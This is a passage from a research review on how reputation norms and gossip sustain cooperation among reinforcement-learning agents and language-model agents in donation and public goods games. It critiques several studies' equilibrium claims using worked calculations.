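Early defection makes judging harder still, because labels can distinguish agents only if they behave differently. If all agents intend to defect and explore with a random action 10% of the time, a judge sees help in only one action out of twenty. The judge then has few chances to learn how to label help, and its labels are almost useless for predicting who would cooperate.

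### The decentralised experiment

In the decentralised version of their experiment, Anastassacos and colleagues pick a random third agent to judge both players after each encounter. The judge sees each player's action and its partner's label, then labels the player 0 or 1. Each agent still has only one label, so the learners can disagree about norms but not about who currently has a good label. There are 16 action rules and 16 norms, so each agent can end up with any of 256 combinations.

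| Help for the learners | Result at b/c = 5 |
|---|---|
| None | defection |
| Half of the agents are fixed discriminators | 30% cooperation among the learners |
| Introspective rewards | better than seeding, but agents don't coordinate their strategies |
| Half fixed discriminators, and introspection at α = 0.6 | 80% cooperation |

Seeding 20% of the agents was enough under a central norm, but when agents also had to learn how to judge, even 50% gave a poor result. This is probably because seeds reward a good label but can't make other judges assign it properly. In a group of ten with five seeds, a good label is worth up to 2.75 to a learner, so helping benefits the learner only if judges are reliable more than 36% of the time. The seeds would make about half of the judgements, so they could nearly guarantee this if they judged by a sound norm, but the article doesn't specify how they judge.

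When the combination of seeds and introspection worked, the learners settled on image scoring and the discriminator's action rule about 75% of the time. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that an agent's own actions provided enough information to guide the learners.

Stern judging would also be hard to discover, because it judges an action by the partner's label and so works only if that label already means something. Early in a run, labels are close to random. A judge using stern judging would give a 1 to about half of the agents that helped and about half of those that refused, so the new labels would be as uninformative as the old ones. Under image scoring, a label is informative after a single judgement.

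Image scoring can't explain 80% cooperation by itself, however, because discriminators who use it help each other only half the time. The result would make sense if about a quarter of judgements excused justified refusals. An agent facing a bad partner would then get a good label about 29% of the time, and an agent facing a good partner 95% of the time. The share g of good labels would satisfy

$$g = 0.95g + 0.29(1-g),$$

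so about 85% of labels would be good and agents would help about 82% of the time. If judges also mislabelled one agent in twenty while exploring, the figure would be about 74%. A little leniency from some judges may therefore have made up for the weakness of the norm most of them used.

### When everyone has a private opinion

Even agents that share a norm can disagree if each keeps its own record of who is good. Glynatsi and colleagues derived exact stability conditions that allow for errors, but only when labels are public, so that everyone sees the same label even when it is wrong. With private records, an error makes one observer disagree with the rest, and that observer then judges later actions differently too.

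Stern judging is especially vulnerable. An observer using it approves of a donor if the donor's action matches the observer's own opinion of the recipient. Two observers who see the same action will therefore agree about the donor only if they already agreed about the recipient. If each misreads an action with probability ε, exactly one of them is wrong with probability δ = 2ε(1 − ε). When everyone sees every action, the chance a that two observers agree about someone changes to

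$$a' = (1-\delta)a + \delta(1-a).$$

Agreement between two observers eventually falls to one half for any error rate above zero. At an error rate of 5%, it falls from 100% to about 67% after everyone has been judged five times, and to 56% after ten. Under image scoring, an observer's opinion of the recipient doesn't affect the judgment, so two observers still agree about 90% of the time.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all the leading-eight norms this way. In their main simulations, 50 agents observe 90% of the interactions between others and misread 5% of what they see. Agents imitate successful strategies, choosing among one leading-eight norm, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. The benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is 5.

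| Norm | Share of time in use | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89% | resists defectors, but its users often misjudge each other |
| An unnamed norm, L1 | 30% | unconditional cooperators replace it, then defectors replace them |
| Staying | 24% | same cycle |
| Judging | 50% | its users come to see everyone as bad, so they always defect |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | defectors can earn a good reputation by refusing each other |
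| Stern judging | 0% | opinions become random |

The remaining two norms were used less than 1% of the time. Stern judging and simple standing, which did best with public labels, both failed. Even consistent standing, which differs from stern judging only in requiring the actor to help when both agents are bad, rarely produced more than about 65% cooperation.

A single disagreement can spread through a population. Suppose everyone is considered good, except that one observer mistakenly thinks Ann is bad. Other agents keep helping Ann. Under stern judging, the observer then thinks badly of them too, because they helped someone it considers bad. When it refuses to help them, others think badly of it in turn. Hilbe and colleagues found that the population can split into two groups, each approving only of its own members. Lee and colleagues likewise found that how fast a norm recovers from a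 disagreement depends mainly on whether a good agent that helps a bad one is judged good or bad.

Forgiveness works well in repeated games between two players, but Schmid (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, found that it makes the problem worse when observers forgive independently, because each act of forgiveness creates a new disagreement. Occasionally helping someone with a bad reputation does less harm, but it benefits defectors, and it improved cooperation under only one of the eight norms.

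More detailed records worked better. Schmid let each observer keep a score from −5 to 5 for every other agent, raise or lower it by one after each observed action, and count an agent as good if its score was high enough. With these scores, a single misread action seldom changed an observer's opinion, and four of the eight norms could evolve and sustain high cooperation despite the noise. Schmid also analysed a forgiving version of image scoring, in which an agent judges others by their last action but sometimes excuses a refusal. If everyone uses it, no one can do better by switching to any other strategy, though some strategies may do equally well.

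Observers can also compare opinions. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), a news article about the study by Hilbe and colleagues, mentions early numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and raises cooperation. Two recent learning methods include such comparisons.

### LR2: a reputation that changes the reward

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, place 400 learners on a square grid, where each plays with its four neighbours. In their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), every agent trains two neural networks. One decides whether to cooperate, based on the agent's own reputation and its neighbours', and the other rates the neighbours. An agent's reputation, ρ, is a running average of the ratings it receives and lies between 0 and 1. The agent learns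 from a scaled version of its game payoff u:

$$[\beta + (1-\beta)\rho]\,u.$$

With β = 0.5, an agent keeps its whole payoff if its reputation is 1 and half of it if its reputation is 0.

In most of the tests, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.33 and the temptation T is between 1.30 and 1.37, so the original game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0. A cooperator's payoffs stay the same, but a defector's temptation falls to βT. With T = 1.3 and β = 0.5, the payoffs (R, S, T, P) become (1, −0.33, 0.65, 0), which makes the game a stag hunt. The formula penalizes defectors directly, so nobody has to refuse to help them.

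We can use these payoffs to calculate how many of an agent's neighbours must cooperate before cooperating gives the higher reward, and compare that number with the cooperation Ren and colleagues report.

| β | T | Temptation after scaling | Cooperating neighbours needed | Reported cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 49% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.69 | 51% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 1.30 | 0.78 | 60% | 82% |
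| 0.6 | 1.37 | 0.82 | 65% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 1.30 | 0.91 | 79% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 0.96 | 89% | 0% |

The calculation is idealised, since cooperators' reputations were sometimes only about 0.75, but it fits the results well. Cooperation is nearly complete when the threshold is about one half, the same as the initial share of cooperators, and collapses as the threshold rises. The reward must first create the better equilibrium or make it easier to reach. The learners still have to reach it, which they do partly by forming clusters of cooperators.

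Ren and colleagues separate the two effects by setting β = 1, so that agents can see reputations but their rewards don't change.

| Game (T, S) | No reputations | Reputations as information only | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild prisoner's dilemma (1.1, −0.1) | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Stronger prisoner's dilemma (1.3, −0.3) | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Stag hunt (0.9, −0.1) | 10% | 98% | 100% |
| Stag hunt (0.7, −0.3) | 28% | 99% | 100% |

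Information was enough for learners to cooperate in the stag hunts and the mild dilemma, but in the stronger dilemma they cooperated only when the reward changed.

It is less clear how much the learned ratings contribute. The method is meant to reward an agent for ratings that lead its neighbours to treat it better. The printed formula takes the agent's payoff from each neighbour, subtracts its average payoff per neighbour, and adds up the differences. That sum is always zero, so the code presumably uses the differences separately. The method also penalises agents for disagreeing with others who rate the same neighbour. A small penalty improved cooperation, but cooperation could fall when agreement was given as much weight as reward.

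Ren and colleagues also replaced the learned ratings with fixed norms. At T = 1.30, cooperation was 80% under image scoring, 52% under simple standing and zero under stern judging. They conclude that LR2 consistently does better, but don't report the β for this comparison. If β was 0.6, as in several of their other tests, LR2's 82% is hardly better than image scoring. At T = 1.37, simple standing reached 37%, compared with 15% for LR2. Most of LR2's advantage may therefore come from the changed reward rather than better judgement.

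The method also depends on nearly all agents using it. With β = 0.6 and T = 1.30, replacing 10% of the agents with ones that learn mainly from their game payoffs reduced cooperation from 82% to 35%, and replacing 30% ended it. LR2 worked well when agents met one or four random partners per round but failed with eight.

### COOPER: learning to judge from ordinary rewards

Another drawback of the scaled reward is that how much of a cooperator's loss to a defector it counts depends on the cooperator's own reputation. It counts the whole loss if that reputation is 1, but only half if it is 0 and β is 0.5. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise LR2 for this in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and leave the game's rewards unchanged.

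In their method, COOPER, each agent holds a private opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1. All opinions start at 0. A round has three steps:

1. Agents share their opinions with their neighbours in a social network, and a gossip module combines what each agent hears with its own opinions.
2. The agent meets a random partner, and a policy module decides whether to cooperate.
3. An interaction module revises the agent's opinion of that partner, using their last two encounters.

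During training, the policy module receives the opinion formed after the encounter instead of the one the agent had when it acted. The reward can then adjust the modules that formed the opinion as well as the policy, which gives the agents a learning signal for judging that the 2021 learners lacked. But that opinion already reflects the action whose probability training is adjusting.

Song and colleagues first put one COOPER agent among nine fixed agents that cooperate only with partners rated above 0.5. On their own, the fixed agents defect forever, because all ratings start at 0 and nobody helps first. The COOPER agent learned to help often enough to earn a good reputation. It also raised its opinion of agents that helped in return, and when it was at the centre of the network, gossip spread these opinions until the others began to help one another. This is a clear case of equilibrium selection,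 since one learner moved the group from defection to cooperation without changing the payoffs.

The harder test is self-play, in which every agent is learning. The main experiments use ten agents, with a benefit b of 0.5 and a cost c of 0.3, a ratio of only 1.67. The best results came from a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many connections and most have few.

| Scale-free network in self-play | Cooperation |
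|---|---|
| 10 agents, opinions start at 0 | 73% |
| 10 agents, opinions start at −1 | 56% |
| 10 agents, opinions start at random | 48% |
| 10 agents, opinions start at 1 | 38% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |
| 10 agents that may misreport their opinions | 47% |

Song and colleagues compare COOPER with LR2 and with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that lacks the reputation modules. COOPER produced more cooperation than either across the networks they tested. For the fully connected network, they lowered the cost to 0.1 because LR2 struggled with the harder game, and the PPO agents ended up defecting. COOPER also did better than two methods that train agents to influence how others learn. Cooperation fell without the gossip module and didn't emerge without the interaction module.

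Gossip therefore helped, but not all of the cooperation is indirect reciprocity. Each pair of agents meets about five times per episode, and the interaction module stores their last two encounters, so agents can also respond directly to how a partner treated them.

### A norm that looks backwards

In the fully connected network, the learners settled on a surprising norm. An agent lowers its opinion of a partner by about 1 after helping that partner, and raises it by about 1 after refusing. It helps partners it rates above −0.3 and refuses those it rates below −0.6. Two such agents therefore alternate between helping each other and refusing. Each earns 0.2 in one round and 0 in the next, half of what it would earn by always cooperating.

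Under the leading eight, agents mostly help those who have recently helped others, but here an agent's opinion of another mainly records what the agent itself did last. Agents with many connections in the scale-free network behaved similarly. Those with few connections were more generous, and always helped except after a round of mutual cooperation, when they helped only sometimes.

Song and colleagues claim that the learned policy is a Nash equilibrium and that any deviation reduces an agent's payoff. In the same appendix, they agree that such patterns are "not canonical game-theoretic equilibria" but call them sustainable and computationally stable. Their argument for stability is an example with two agents, A and B, in which B defects once and then returns to the norm. We can extend it to a B that never helps:

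| B's behaviour | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the norm | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Defects in round 1 only | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always defects | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Defecting once doesn't reduce B's total, and it slightly raises B's discounted total under the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, because the gain comes before the loss. Defecting every time earns two and a half times as much as following the norm. A's opinion of B depends only on A's own actions, so A keeps helping every other round whatever B does.

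Under these rules, the norm isn't an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. The trained agents may still punish defectors in ways the example leaves out, since they also use gossip and consider their own reputations. COOPER doesn't change the game's payoffs, so its success in self-play would be a case of equilibrium selection only if the learned behaviour is an equilibrium. A direct test would place a permanent defector among the trained agents and check whether it earns more than they do.

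## Do groups of language-model agents reach the cooperative equilibrium?

A Q-learner starts with a table of arbitrary numbers and revises them over thousands of encounters. An agent built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, starts with what the model learned in training, including a tendency to be helpful and the ordinary meanings of words like "generous" and "selfish". In most of the experiments below, the model never changes, and the agent adapts only because each new prompt contains a longer record of what has happened. Lin and colleagues draw a similar contrast between language-model agents and their own learners, whose signals mean nothing at first.

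In theory, this head start could help, because enough agents might already admire generosity to make a good reputation beneficial from the start. A shared vocabulary should also make the mirror equilibrium unlikely, since agents don't have to discover that praise is good. But a high cooperation rate may only reflect a habit of helping partners regardless of their reputations.

Experimenters also tend to build every agent in a group from the same model. Copies with similar prompts will often choose alike, so a group might all help or all refuse from the start, without passing through the mixed states that matter for Q-learners.

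### An early hint of a tipping point

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donation game. The donor chose how much of its resources to give, and the recipient got twice that amount. No pair met twice. Donors saw what the recipient had given the last time it was a donor, what the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

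Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in the three Claude runs that succeeded, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group ends in mutual defection if its initial cooperation is below some threshold.

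The three groups that started out most generous were also the three that succeeded. We would expect this in a stag hunt, but five runs are weak evidence, because the same match would occur one time in ten even if initial generosity made no difference. The starting levels also arose by chance and were close together, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a group that starts by defecting.

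It also doesn't show that cooperation spread because it earned higher payoffs. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation could therefore have risen simply because Claude tends to write generous strategies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a control without selection to separate these explanations, but its agents trade in a market whose rules they don't know, so it can't show which explanation is right when agents rely on reputations.

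The record of past behaviour seemed to affect cooperation. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened it from three steps to one, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents.

### Incentives or inclination?

The best way to distinguish the two is to remove the incentive and see whether agents still help. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models. Nine copies of a model play 36 encounters, one for each pair, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each agent is the donor four times. The prompt tells agents to care only about their own long-run payoff. After each encounter, the recipient can post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

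Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if there is gossip, the game has no known end, and γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. If agents know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to help in it, so nobody has a reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first.

| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, known end | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, no known end, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
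| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 2% | 1% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 0% | 52% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 54% | 24% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 96% | 100% | 99% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium only in the last column. o4-mini and DeepSeek in reasoning mode, where it works through the problem before answering, follow the incentives almost perfectly. GPT-4o Mini helps nearly everyone whenever there is gossip, whether or not helping benefits it, so its 99% in the last column is weak evidence about equilibrium selection. The other models fall in between.

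Even the first two models were responding more to a description of the incentives than to experience. Every version of the game stopped after 36 encounters, including the one presented as endless, and γ was only a number in the prompt. Each agent was the donor only four times, so it had little chance to learn by trial and error. The prompt also included a warning to donors that the recipient's message may affect how others treat them later, which points towards the cooperative equilibrium. The main runs also included a short guide to equilibrium reasoning, but both models cooperated 100% of the time without it.

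The finding that reasoning models defect when nobody can see their reputation may not generalise. *SODE* (2026) reports that in episodes without reputation cues, reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and ordinary instruction-following models only 20%. Both kinds of model cooperated more with partners who had high reputation scores. These rates measure individual choices, so they don't show which equilibrium a group would reach.

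### Can the same model end up in either equilibrium?

Zhu and colleagues point out that universal defection is still an equilibrium with gossip, but their groups all start with an empty message log rather than a history of defection. When they added a permanent defector, the other agents helped it less and less as criticism accumulated. With most models, the regular agents also earned more than a pair of defectors who praised each other and slandered everyone else. So a cooperative group can withstand a few defectors, but we don't know whether a defecting group could recover.

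Some models may cooperate almost fully in some runs and hardly at all in others. Gemini's 60% average comes from five runs and has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The standard error would be 24 points if the agents had cooperated fully in three runs and not at all in two, and 14 points if the runs had been spread evenly from 20% to 100%. Most of Gemini's runs were therefore probably close to one extreme or the other, though the paper doesn't give results for individual runs. Qwen3's results may have split in the same way, but its printed standard error of 24 points is higher than is possible for five runs averaging 69%.

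Small changes in the set-up also had large effects. When donors could post their own account of what they had done, cooperation fell from 69% to zero with Qwen3 and from 94% to 15% with Llama 4. Removing a step in which agents reflect on past rounds reduced cooperation to zero with Qwen3 and Kimi K2 but raised it to 98% with Gemini. These results are consistent with groups that start near a tipping point, but the changes could also have altered how each model interpreted the game.

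A direct test would be to give agents a log full of refusals and criticism and see whether they begin to help. If they don't, experimenters could add fixed discriminators until they do, as Anastassacos and colleagues did with Q-learners.

### Do agents agree on what a label means?

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. In one version, they explained in the prompt that 1 signals approval and 0 is a warning, and in the other they left the digits unexplained.

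| What recipients can send | Average of the eight models | o4-mini | DeepSeek, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 86% | 98% | 100% |
| Digits with an agreed meaning | 77% | 99% | 100% |
| Digits without an agreed meaning | 43% | 20% | 82% |

Agents running o4-mini cooperated almost universally when one line explained the signals, and defected widely when that line was left out. In one example without the explanation, an o4-mini donor refuses to help because nobody has agreed what the signals mean, so receiving a good one might not benefit it. The recipient, another copy of o4-mini, then sends a 0 to mark the refusal, which is the usual meaning. The two copies may well have read the digits the same way, but the donor couldn't count on others to act on them. If this example is typical, that uncertainty hindered cooperation more than any disagreement about what the digits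 meant. The paper doesn't report whether any group adopted the reverse meaning.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation in their experiments may depend on assumptions about reputation and punishment that the models picked up in training. They suggest studying agents that have to learn their own conventions. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) study reinforcement learners instead of language models, but fixed rules determine which behaviour the agents approve of. The agents gossip by averaging numerical opinions with their neighbours, and an agent's reputation directly changes its reward. Wu and Silva find that gossip encourages cooperation, but this isn't evidence about how language models would behave.

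### How language models judge others

A group's norm depends on how its members judge one another. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-player public goods game. Each player can contribute 1 to a pool, which is multiplied and shared equally among all three. Wei and colleagues first searched 262,144 combinations of norm and action rule for ones that keep cooperation stable. Under the 128 most successful combinations, a player should contribute if both of the others have good reputations. If exactly one has a bad reputation, a player with a good reputation should refuse, and refusing does not damage its reputation.

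The models' judgements were closer to image scoring. In almost every case, they approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing, whatever the other players' reputations. When the prompt included background on how norms sustain cooperation, they approved of refusals more often, especially when both other players had bad reputations. But when exactly one of the others had a bad reputation, they approved of a good player's refusal in only a minority of trials.

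The wording may have encouraged leniency towards contributors. Wei and colleagues called the actions X and Y to avoid loaded terms, but they described X as voluntarily taking on a personal burden for a shared outcome, which most people would approve of.

The models judged isolated cases and never played the game, so this experiment can't show which equilibrium they would reach. The paper's theoretical analysis does find that, under 12 of the 128 combinations, a population in which everyone follows the same cooperative rule has two stable outcomes, one with mostly good reputations and one with mostly bad. When few players have good reputations, a player with a bad one rarely meets enough of them to redeem itself. A group could therefore stay stuck in defection even while everyone follows the cooperative rule.

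*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) studied language models' judgements in the two-player donation game and found that most model families were moving from image scoring towards simple standing. In the paper's mathematical model, this shift improves cooperation, but only Llama 3.3 70B's norm achieved maximum cooperation. Nearly all of the models' judgements also varied with the gender and cultural background suggested by the players' names, and even more with the context. This inconsistency would weaken the link between helping and a good reputation.

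### Starting with an aggressive majority

The experiment that comes closest to starting from defection did not include reputations. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma between fixed partners. The models then turned the strategies into programs. In a simulation of 12 agents running these programs, the more successful attitudes spread until only one attitude remained. The models did not take part in the simulation, so the experiment tests the strategies they write rather than how they adapt.

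Some simulations began with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. If payoffs made no difference, aggression would take over in 67% of them. It took over in only 12% with strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from a plain description of the game, but in 65% with strategies that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from a prompt presenting the game as a real-world scenario. When simulations began with equal numbers of each type, aggression took over in 2% and 24%, respectively.

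The average payoffs help explain the difference:

| Strategies | Cooperative vs cooperative | Cooperative vs aggressive | Aggressive vs cooperative | Aggressive vs aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain prompt | 2.98 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scenario prompt | 2.57 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 1.29 |

Claude's cooperative strategies score higher than its aggressive ones against both kinds of partner, so universal aggression isn't an equilibrium. Gemini's strategies produce a stag hunt. Without the neutral strategies, cooperation scores higher than aggression once the cooperative share of agents passes about 28%. By the same comparison, aggression is stable in only three of the twelve sets of strategies, and only barely in one of those. Mistakes make aggression much harder to escape. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, an aggressive majority took over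 in 60% of the simulations with the Claude strategies.

Zúñiga Bolívar also finds that GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas the OpenAI model came last in the 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes. How AI companies' models rank in one experiment therefore doesn't reliably predict how their later models will behave in another.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) let strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini spread by imitation in three games about shared resources. Large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games, while cooperation partly survived in groups of four in two of them. The games had no reputation system to make cooperation worthwhile, so the selfishness isn't necessarily a failure to coordinate.

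A model's performance also depends on which other models are in the population. *CoopEval* (2026) tests both repetition and reputation in mixed groups of models, and simulates what happens as the better-performing models become more common. In one case, Qwen-30B had the second-highest score in an equal mix of models but the second-lowest once the population had adapted. The simulation starts from an equal mix, so it doesn't test whether a population can escape defection either.

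Adding a few dependable agents may help language models cooperate, as it does with Q-learners. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), groups of language models typically began by investing about 55% of their resources in a common project, then gradually invested less. The decline stopped when 10% of the group were "anchoring agents", whose role was to sustain cooperation, and reversed when 20% were. GPT-4.1 began as the most cooperative model, but its cooperation declined fastest without anchoring agents.
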